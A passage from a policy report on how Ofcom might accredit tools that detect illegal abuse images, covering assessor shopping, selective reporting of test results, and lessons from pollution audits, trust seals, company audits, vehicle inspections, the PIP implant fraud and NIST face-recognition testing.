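|---|---|
| Developer tries all five and hides refusals | 53% |
| Developer chooses the most lenient | 30% |
| Ofcom draws one at random | 13% |
| Ofcom draws two at random and both must pass the tool | 1.5% |
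| Ofcom appoints one permanently | Between 2% and 30% |

If Ofcom cannot tell in advance which assessors are strict, assigning assessors at random is safer than appointing one permanently. If it can tell, it should appoint a good one. However, random assignment treats applicants unequally, because a tool is more likely to pass if it goes to a lenient assessor. Ofcom could measure the differences by sending some tools to two assessors, and then retrain or drop assessors that passed too many tools.

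If a developer that fails were randomly assigned a new assessor each time it reapplied, it could keep reapplying until one passed it. Ofcom would need to prevent this, for example by sending the developer back to the same assessor or giving the new one the full record of earlier assessments. Random assignment also wouldn't stop assessors from selling consulting services to the developers they judge, so Ofcom would need a separate rule for that.

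The choice between one assessor and several may depend on the number of applicants. If only a few developers apply each year, each of five assessors would get little practice and would still need staff who understand both classifiers and the rules for handling illegal material. Ofcom could start with one assessor and occasionally pay a second body to repeat its work, which would catch some mistakes without requiring a full panel.

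### Shopping among tests

A developer facing a single assessor can still run many tests and submit only the favourable results. Selecting evidence this way is easier than shopping among assessors because nobody outside the company sees the failures.

Take a tool with a true false positive rate of 1%. In a test on 1,000 lawful images chosen at random, it will wrongly flag 10 on average, but chance will push some results higher and others lower. The chance of exactly $k$ errors is

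$$P(k)=\binom{1000}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{1000-k}$$

Adding these up for zero to five errors gives a 6.6% chance that the tool scores 0.5% or better in one test. If the developer runs ten independent tests, the chance that at least one of them comes out that well is

$$1-(1-0.066)^{10}\approx 0.50$$

The same formula applies as for trying five assessors, with tests in place of assessors. On average, the best of the ten tests shows 5.5 errors, a false positive rate of 0.55%. With a hundred tests, the best averages about 0.3%. Every figure the developer submits is a real result, but the tool's true error rate is two or three times the submitted rate.

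Larger tests reduce the role of luck. If each of the ten tests uses 100,000 images, the best result averages about 0.95%. Larger tests do not help if the developer picks easy images, because they then give a precise estimate of the tool's performance on easy images only.

An applicant can also influence the evidence by deciding when to stop collecting it. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, modelled an "informer", such as a drug company, that pays for research bit by bit to persuade an evaluator to grant approval. They compared the outcome with a benchmark from the statistician Abraham Wald, in which a single decision-maker pays for the research and decides when there is enough evidence to approve or reject. An applicant wants approval, so it may stop as soon as the evidence just meets the evaluator's standard, or give up if meeting that standard looks too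 expensive.

Henry and Ottaviani found that if research is expensive enough, society does best when the informer makes the decision. This is an argument against demanding endless evidence from developers, since an assessor that does not pay for tests may ask for more of them than are worth running. But their measure of welfare adds up only the payoffs of the informer and the evaluator, so people whom a tool wrongly reports to the police count only as far as the evaluator cares about them. An earlier draft (Henry and Ottaviani, 2014) also covered applicants that strategically withhold information.

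Selective evidence can be more informative than a random test. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the best results from a larger sample with the same number of randomly chosen ones. When errors are normally distributed, a decision-maker that knows about the selection learns more from the best results. For the tool with a 1% error rate, the number of errors has a standard deviation of about 3.1 in a single test but only 1.5 in the best of ten. An assessor that knows there were ten tests can therefore correct for the selection and make a slightly better estimate than from one random test.

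The assessor has to know the number of tests, as Milgrom's buyers did. If it does not know and assumes the worst, it would penalise honest developers. Suppose an honest developer runs a single test, finds ten errors in 1,000 images and reports them. An assessor that assumes this was the best of ten tests will infer a true error rate of about 1.6%. Honest developers would then have a reason to start selecting too.

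### Ways to limit selective evidence

One remedy is to register tests in advance. The developer would tell the assessor which version of the tool it will test, on what data and at what threshold, and the assessor would ignore any unregistered result. This works in a drug trial because nobody knows how the patients will respond. But software usually gives the same result whenever it runs on the same images, so a developer could run the test privately first and register it only if the tool did well. Registration therefore works best when the developer has not had access to the data.

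The developer could instead disclose every run. In the example, the ten tests cover 10,000 images in total, and their combined rate would usually be within 0.2 percentage points of 1%. The assessor could ask for the logs of every evaluation of the submitted version, along with the developer's reasons for discounting any of them, such as a crash. Asking for the results of every earlier version as well could make the useful ones hard to find. The assessor would also have trouble proving that a log was complete, though an information notice from Ofcom would make it riskier to leave something out.

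The strongest protection is test data that the assessor holds and the developer has never seen. The developer then cannot choose easy images, rehearse the test or hide a bad result. Ofcom's proposed audit lacks this protection because Ofcom decided against independent performance testing.

Even secret test data loses its value if the assessor lets developers try too often. A developer that submits ten slightly different versions and sees the score for each can keep the version that happened to suit those images. The assessor should limit the number of attempts, report only a pass or a refusal, and replace some of the data between rounds.

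An assessor could hold the data for a false positive test without breaking the law against possessing abuse images, because the test needs only lawful images. It would still have to protect people's privacy, since the most useful lawful images would include children at the beach or in the bath. The assessor would also need to know how much illegal content the tool catches at the same threshold. A body that already holds abuse images lawfully could measure that separately and send the assessor only the result.

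## Experiments on auditors and voluntary disclosure

Economic models predict that assessors will be lenient with the firms that choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They changed who chose, paid and checked the pollution auditors at about half of 473 industrial plants.

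### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Under the ordinary system, a plant with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

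But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010. It left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four parts:

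1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

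Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect a visit. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of readings within the legal limit, according to auditors rather than back-checks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
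| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 standard deviations too low |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Under the old one, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of back-check readings exceeded it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, low enough to show compliance without looking too good. Some of this clustering remained under the new system.

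Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new system, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

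Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant slightly above the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found a plant at more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore exposed the worst polluters to a much higher risk of these penalties than plants that narrowly failed.

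The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from ending the plants' choice of auditor, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked its work, and an auditor facing back-checks would still have a reason to be lenient if it needed the plant to rehire it.

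The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that year might explain the jump. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised someone might check those plants too. That would suggest that checking helps even when the plant chooses its auditor.

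Audits were compulsory in both groups, so the experiment can't show whether plants would have volunteered for either system. Even so, not every plant filed a report. In the first year, 74% of plants under the old system and 70% under the new one did, compared with 64% and 70% in the second year. Some of the plants that didn't file had closed or were not eligible, while others chose to risk a penalty. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system avoided filing, so the regulator may have been missing reports from some of the plants it most needed to examine.

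Gujarat later adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations and supported this one, the Control Board in 2012 approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academics, and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a particular plant. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the experimental system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warned that the results might weaken over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with auditors.

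### How people read silence

Laboratory experiments can test voluntary disclosure more directly, because participants may stay silent. Unravelling, in which everyone with good news discloses it, works only if people assume the worst about those who say nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender privately learns a number and must either show the true number to a receiver or stay silent. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more if the guess is high, and the receiver earns more if it is accurate.

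Senders disclosed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would guess were accurate on average.

Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, built on this game using the numbers 1 to 5. Senders with a 1 or a 2 stayed silent 83.5% of the time. Senders disclosed 57.2% of all numbers, which implies that the hidden ones averaged about 2 if all five came up equally often. But receivers who saw no number guessed close to 3, the average of all five, as if they had learned nothing from the silence. A sender with a 1 could therefore expect a guess about two points too high by staying silent.

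Receivers can learn to be more sceptical. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not sceptical enough when they did not get repeated feedback. Farina and Leccese report that, with feedback, the gap between theory and behaviour tended to disappear as participants learned, as it had in experiments from 1989 and 1991.

Scepticism among receivers may not be enough to make everyone disclose. Farina and Leccese describe a 2015 experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann in which unravelling was incomplete even though a computer played the receiver, which ruled out naive guesses.

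Farina and Leccese also tried giving each sender two numbers, which the sender could disclose together, separately or not at all. The researchers expected receivers who saw only one number to become suspicious about the other. Senders expected this too, so they disclosed 1s and 2s 33.4% of the time, up from 16.5%. But receivers became no more sceptical and still guessed close to 3 when a number was missing. The increase in disclosure might therefore fade if senders learned that withholding a number did not make receivers more suspicious.

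### Choosing which evidence to show

A developer can submit only its best few results instead of staying silent. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* by giving senders genuine but noisy evidence about a hidden value. The sender wanted the receiver to guess a high value and could show at most one piece of evidence in some versions and at most three in others. The sender held ten pieces, fifty pieces, or only as many as it could show, and both players knew how many it held.

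Senders who had no spare evidence often hid the unfavourable pieces. Those with ten or fifty pieces rarely left a space empty, because they could fill it with something favourable. Receivers became more sceptical as the sender's pool of evidence grew, but they still guessed too high. Their mistakes were about as large for selected evidence as for missing evidence, but selection caused more distortion overall because it was much more common.

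An example shows why a large pool of tests makes a good result less informative. Suppose a good tool gets a perfect score in 30% of tests and a bad tool in 10%. If each developer reports the best result from the tests it ran, the chance of reporting a perfect score is as follows:

| Tests run | Good tool | Bad tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 99% |

After one test, a perfect score is three times as likely to come from the good tool, but after fifty the assessor learns almost nothing from it. Farina and colleagues prove a general version of this for their model, in which evidence can take only a limited number of values. If the sender can show only a fixed number of pieces, the receiver eventually learns nothing as the pool of evidence grows.

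Farina and colleagues conclude that forcing senders to fill every space does little when they have plenty of evidence to choose from. By the same reasoning, a rule that every developer must submit three test results would barely affect one that had run fifty, since it would already be submitting three good ones. Knowing how many tests the developer had run would help the assessor more, because receivers in the experiment responded to that information. But they responded too little, so an assessor should calculate how much selection could have improved the results instead of relying on its own scepticism.

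A minority of senders were more honest than the theory predicts. They showed their best evidence when the hidden value was high but consistently held it back when the value was low, apparently to avoid misleading the receiver. Forcing these senders to disclose could remove useful information, because their silence indicated a low value. Farina and colleagues also note that people tend to be more truthful than theory predicts in experiments where they are free to lie, although receivers trust them too much.

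### Who hires the auditor

The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, but a laboratory experiment can change who hires the auditor and nothing else. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) compared rules that let managers hire and fire auditors with rules that gave investors this power. They could also measure violations of independence directly, which is difficult in real audits. Auditors violated their independence less often when investors had this power.

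Mayhew and Pike's experiment is better evidence than the Gujarat experiment that who chooses the auditor matters by itself, but it gave the choice to people who lose money when an audit is wrong. A platform buying a detection tool has a similar interest in accurate results, but one that wants to avoid a Technology Notice might prefer an assessor that fails every tool. Letting platforms choose could therefore replace one bias with another.

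Changing who formally appoints the auditor may also achieve little if managers still influence the decision. *The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* (2018) examined this problem under rules that force companies to change auditors or put the audit out to tender. It measured investment recommendations, so its results concern investors' confidence in an audit rather than the auditor's honesty.

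Sellers may also misjudge how much an independent auditor is worth to them. Marshall (2015) ran a market over several periods in which auditors differed in independence and expertise. Sellers, unlike buyers, greatly overvalued both qualities at first, then lowered their valuations after feedback. If vendors of detection tools behave similarly, some may apply to a new accreditation scheme because they expect too much from it, and applications may fall once they see what platforms will pay.

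### Applying the results to detection tools

None of these experiments involved software developers or an assessor of technical evidence. Gujarat's auditors most closely resemble the outside bodies that developers might hire to verify their test results. Letting developers choose and pay their verifiers would recreate the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. Ofcom could copy the remedy used there by assigning verifiers, fixing their fees and repeating some of their tests.

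The Gujarat results are less relevant to the official assessor, because developers could not choose their assessor if Ofcom appointed only one. False information is more likely to come from the developer's own file, and assigning assessors at random would not make developers more honest when they prepare it.

A 20% rate of back-checks would also deter a developer less than an auditor. If an auditor falsifies its readings on fifteen visits, each with an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one check is about 96%. A developer that submits one tool faces only a 20% chance. In the earlier example of a pass worth £500,000, the assessor had to catch at least 25% of lies to deter them. Ofcom would therefore need to check more than one application in five, or impose larger penalties.

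Pollution can change between the auditor's visit and the back-check, but the same version of a tool usually gives the same results on the same images, so a software test is easier to repeat in that respect. However, repeating the test on the developer's own images would also reproduce any advantage gained by choosing easy ones, so the checker would need new images.

False figures may be harder to spot under Ofcom's scheme. In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just below the legal limit helped expose the auditors' false reporting. Ofcom's draft standards set no maximum false positive rate, so misreported rates would have no obvious value to cluster around.

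Ofcom can probably learn little from the fall in pollution about whether developers would improve their tools, because Gujarat's regulator could close a polluting plant, while a vendor that fails accreditation can keep selling.

The experiments on silence are more relevant to platforms than to the assessor. Under the draft standards, an unanswered question normally scores zero, so the assessor doesn't have to decide how suspicious to be. A platform looking at an unaccredited tool has no such rule, and may not be suspicious enough about what the vendor leaves out. It may also learn more slowly than the laboratory participants, who could play repeatedly, because it may buy a classifier only once every few years.

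The results on selective evidence apply more directly to the assessor, which must interpret whatever tests the developer submits. A trained statistician should make smaller mistakes than the participants did. But the participants knew how much evidence the sender had, and the assessor may not.

None of the experiments compared optional with compulsory participation. In the disclosure games, senders could withhold information but could not refuse to play. In Gujarat, auditing under the new system did not noticeably reduce the share of plants that filed reports, but those plants risked closure if they filed nothing, and the central pool paid for their audits. The Gujarat result is therefore weak evidence against Ofcom's argument that independent testing would deter applicants.

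Ofcom could test its argument by offering some developers the audit alone and others the audit plus independent testing, then comparing how many applied. The market is small, so the result would be hard to interpret. With ten developers in each group, for example, a difference between eight applications and five could easily be due to chance. Ofcom would learn more by also asking each developer that did not apply what it expected the process to cost and whether free testing would have changed its decision.

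## The record of existing certification and audit schemes

Certification schemes in other fields differ in whether the producer must take part and in who picks the assessor, and both differences matter for detection tools. In the table, the "producer" for a vehicle inspection is the car's owner, who must get the car through the test.

| Scheme | Must the producer take part? | Who picks the assessor? | What happened |
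|---|---|---|---|
| Trust seals for websites (TRUSTe) | No | The website | Sites with the seal were twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it |
| Company audits in the UK | Yes | The company | Companies changed auditors to avoid unfavourable opinions |
| Emissions tests in New York State | Yes | The car owner | Garages with more competitors nearby passed slightly more cars |
| Vehicle inspections in Chilean towns with one operator | Yes | The government | Pass rates rose by nearly 10 percentage points when a rival opened |
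| Medical devices in the European Union | Yes | The manufacturer | A maker of breast implants deceived its assessor for years |
| US government tests of face recognition | No | Nobody, as there is one tester | Hundreds of developers submitted software for published tests |

Gujarat's pollution audits were also compulsory, and the plants chose their auditors until the experiment there ended that choice. Like the US face recognition tests, Ofcom's scheme would be optional and could have a single assessor. But Ofcom's assessor would grade documents, whereas the US tester runs the software itself.

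### Trust seals for websites

In the 2000s, websites could pay an organisation called TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year to display its seal on their registration and checkout pages. To get the seal, a site described its own privacy practices and agreed to take part in a complaints process. No law required a seal, but in 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission had endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

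*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that held a trust seal with sites that didn't. A journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), reports the same main result. Edelman looked up about half a million of the most visited sites in data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to each web form with a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs it found and scan them for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

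| Group | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is good news about a site only if

$$P(\text{seal} \mid \text{trustworthy}) > P(\text{seal} \mid \text{untrustworthy})$$

About 0.17% of trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew this should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

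Voluntary certification can attract the least trustworthy applicants, a problem economists call adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, but a site that sells email addresses can use one to persuade people to hand theirs over. If the certifier rarely refuses anyone, both pay the same kind of fee and the bad site may gain more. Edelman found reports of only two revocations in the first ten years of the privacy certifier TRUSTe. TRUSTe had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

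TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site first had to change its policies, practices or website. The 12% figure shows that TRUSTe turned some applicants away, but not whether they were the right ones to reject.

A better defence of TRUSTe is that its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman replied that users treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. Platforms could make the same mistake if they took a detection tool's accreditation as proof of a low false positive rate, because Ofcom's draft standards set no maximum for that rate.

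Edelman also checked whether TRUSTe's members simply ran more complicated websites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. The result held when he compared only sites with downloads or email forms, and when he controlled for popularity and type of site.

TRUSTe's membership became less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable founding companies gave the seal a good name, which worse sites could exploit until users noticed. He had to judge former members by their current behaviour, so the trend is approximate.

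BBBOnLine's seal had stricter requirements. An applicant had to belong to its local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and go through a detailed evaluation. Its members were less likely than the average site to be untrustworthy, but with only three untrustworthy sites among 287, the difference could be due to chance. The evaluations were slow, applicants faced a backlog, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates at the time of Edelman's study. It then closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

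This supports Ofcom's worry that a demanding optional scheme will attract too few applicants. But websites that found BBBOnLine too strict could buy a seal from TRUSTe instead, whereas a developer that wants its tool to be eligible for a Technology Notice will have no easier certificate to buy unless Ofcom appoints several assessors.

### Company audits

Large companies must have their accounts audited. Shareholders formally appoint the auditor, but managers usually have a lot of influence over the choice. An unfavourable opinion, such as a warning that the company may not survive, can lower the share price and make it harder to raise money, so managers have a reason to look for an auditor who won't give one.

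Early American research concluded that companies didn't get better opinions by switching auditors, because a new auditor's first opinion was generally no better than the old auditor's last. In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, Lennox (2000) used UK data to show that researchers should have compared the new auditor's opinion with what the old auditor would have written if the company had stayed.

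Nobody can observe that opinion, so Lennox estimated it. He used data on companies that kept their auditors as well as companies that switched, and predicted each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion in both cases. The possible gain from switching is

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{unfavourable} \mid \text{keep}) - P(\text{unfavourable} \mid \text{switch})$$

Suppose a struggling company got an unfavourable audit opinion last year and has an 80% chance of another if it keeps its auditor, but a 60% chance if it switches. Switching cuts its risk by 20 percentage points, but most companies in this position will still get an unfavourable opinion afterwards, so a before-and-after comparison makes switching look useless. Lennox found that the predicted reduction in risk from switching was a highly significant predictor of which UK companies changed auditors.

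Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that opinion-shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others. A company might dismiss its auditor late because it waited to see what the auditor was likely to write, took longer to find a compliant replacement, or wanted to leave the new auditor less time to find problems.

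The American result came despite much tougher disclosure rules. A US company had to report a change of auditor promptly, along with any disagreements and any modified opinions from the previous two years. UK companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange of a change. If Ofcom allowed several assessors, requiring developers to disclose earlier refusals would probably reduce opinion-shopping without ending it.

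Audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's audit, may not stop opinion-shopping either. Lennox found that these committees were more likely to disapprove of auditor dismissals motivated by opinion-shopping, but that independent members were then more likely to leave the committee. Managers may have pushed them out, or the members may have resigned in protest.

Later studies have found opinion-shopping in other settings. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that Spanish companies succeeded at opinion-shopping by switching audit firms, but not by switching partners within a firm. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues) found that companies shopped for opinions on their internal controls mainly where auditors faced a lot of competition.

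These studies infer motives from predicted opinions, but a company can have a good reason to switch auditors. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research which found that clients who moved to another office of the same audit firm got better opinions about their survival. The researchers concluded that these clients mostly wanted specialists who could judge them accurately. A developer might likewise leave an assessor that doesn't understand its technology.

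Switching auditors can also cause mistakes even when the new auditor is not lenient. Lennox (1998), in *Bankrupcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found that UK managers switched auditors to avoid unfavourable reports. He also found that new auditors were less accurate because they knew less about the company. An assessor taking over a developer's application would have the same disadvantage unless it received the earlier assessor's file.

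### Vehicle inspections

Motorists in New York State can take their cars to any licensed garage for the compulsory emissions test. The state sets the price (about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied), so garages can't compete on it. Many garages also do repairs, which are worth far more to them than the test fee. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

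*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles of a facility raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93%, so about 7,000 of every 100,000 cars would fail. With one more competitor nearby, about 70 of those would pass.

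The effect is small, but several details suggest that it comes from cheating. Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for its neighbourhood. Garages that tested only their own organisation's fleet, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when more garages were nearby. New garages, which needed to win customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

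The clearest evidence comes from a rule that was looser for older cars. The test reads faults from a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes just beforehand. The computer then has to run its checks again. The test allowed cars from model years 1996 to 2000 two unfinished checks but newer cars only one, which made the newer cars harder to cheat with. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars but had little effect on the newer ones.

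In 2010 New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages. Following these audits and consumer complaints, it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

The small effect in New York may be misleading because most garages there already had rivals. In Chile, the government decides how many firms can inspect cars in each town, and about half of the markets outside the capital have only one firm. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied 13 markets where the government let in another firm. They used over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to compare the same vehicles at the same stations before and after the change.

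When a competitor entered, a vehicle's chance of passing inspection at the existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected about half as many cars. The increase was largest where the existing station had been a monopoly. It began at least six months before the competitor opened, and Barahona and colleagues attribute this early start to stations building a reputation for easy passes.

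Inspectors from Chile's transport ministry made unannounced visits to car inspection stations every week, and the ministry could end a firm's contract, but the stations still became more lenient. Stations in Chile may not repair cars, so they were competing only for inspection fees.

Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competing stations, and also found almost no effect. They conclude that most of the damage comes from the first competitor. If so, an Ofcom scheme with two competing assessors could be nearly as lenient as one with five.

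They also found that air pollution rose by about 20% after a competitor entered. Some of the increase could be due to traffic, because the government mostly added stations where the number of vehicles was growing. The rise in pass rates is stronger evidence because it comes from tracking individual vehicles.

Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each market to a single operator, chosen by competitive tender. They found little sign that service suffered under monopoly, except that inspections took longer, possibly because stations were doing them properly. Where a single operator is politically impossible, they suggest assigning each driver to a particular station. Single operators are unusual in the United States. In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder counted 27 states that used several private firms, 11 that ran their own stations and one that licensed a private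 monopoly.

Chile's experience with vehicle inspections is a good argument for a single assessor of detection tools. But a strict single assessor could lose applicants, because developers can choose not to apply to Ofcom, whereas Chilean drivers have to get an inspection even if the only station in town is strict.

### Medical devices and the PIP breast implants

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a high-risk medical device needs a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has approved to assess devices. Most are private companies. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and the certificate gives access to the whole EU market.

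In 1997 Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the company visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its certification file, and hid the evidence before auditors visited. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. In 2013, a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

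PIP picked its own assessor but kept the same notified body, TÜV Rheinland, throughout, so opinion-shopping doesn't explain the failure. TÜV Rheinland said it was also a victim of the fraud. A single assessor appointed by the government could have missed the industrial silicone too, if it had announced its visits and relied on PIP's documents.

Ofcom's audit-based assessment has the same weakness. A developer could submit an accurate file about one version of a classifier and sell platforms a different one. PIP's invoices might have exposed its fraud, because the company bought too little medical gel to fill the implants it made. An assessor of detection tools could look for similar evidence outside the application, such as error rates recorded by platforms that already use the tool.

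The EU still let manufacturers choose their notified body, but with restrictions. Its Medical Devices Regulation, which began to apply in 2021, barred manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. Manufacturers also had to declare any earlier application they had withdrawn or another notified body had refused. As a general rule, a lead auditor could not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

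Other changes dealt more directly with what PIP had done. Notified bodies had to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the product, or of items coming off the production line, against the manufacturer's file. For software, the equivalent would be to obtain a copy of the tool from a platform that uses it and check that it matches the accredited version.

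### Government tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a voluntary scheme that relies much less on developers' own claims. Developers send NIST their face recognition software, and NIST runs it on its own computers and images. In the one-to-one test, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, and in the one-to-many test, it searches for a person in a large collection.

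Developers have been keen to take part. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, 296 developers had submitted 814 algorithms to the one-to-one test between 2017 and 2022, and 105 had submitted 369 to the one-to-many test between 2018 and 2022. Companies, universities and research institutes from any country can enter. The video test described in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* was free.

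A good result is valuable advertising. ROC (2025), an American vendor, used its NIST performance to promote its products. The tests can also help unknown newcomers. Singal (2026) reports in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* that the little-known company TrueSight Laboratories rose to prominence in the one-to-many rankings in September.

NIST takes several precautions against developers tailoring their software to its face recognition test. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explained that NIST supplies no training images and does not allow the software to learn from the test images. NIST normally lets developers submit only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune their software to the hidden data. If a program tries to contact an outside server,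 NIST stops all of that developer's tests and deletes its reports.

Grother and colleagues also listed child exploitation images among the types of picture the software might have to handle. They could not give developers examples, so they described the difficulties, such as faces at odd angles or partly hidden by hair or limbs.

NIST's approach lets developers enter a face recognition test without holding the images. A developer's lack of access to abuse images therefore need not prevent Ofcom from testing its tool, although recognising abuse is a different task from recognising a face, and Ofcom would still have to find a lawful source of test data.

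Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), nobody can take part anonymously, and once NIST has the software it publishes all results under the organisation's name. NIST has since renamed the tests, but the procedures for taking part are unchanged, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* page. The published results include unflattering ones. In January 2026 one algorithm from Entrust, a large identity company, ranked 178th in a category that compares visa and border photographs, as reported in Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

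Developers can still hide a good deal:

- A developer can test its software privately and never enter. It can also withdraw before NIST receives the software, and NIST's reports won't mention it.
- The software doesn't have to be on sale. A vendor could submit a slow, accurate research version and sell customers a faster one.
- A developer with a poor result can try again four months later. NIST's main results page normally lists only each developer's two latest algorithms, although older reports stay in an archive.
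- A vendor can advertise its best category. The Entrust algorithm ranked anywhere from 131st to 181st in the four categories that Biometric Update listed.

NIST's results page limits how selectively developers can present evidence, but does not prevent selective reporting entirely. An official accreditation scheme could limit it further by testing only products on sale and requiring developers who quote one NIST-style result to disclose all of them.

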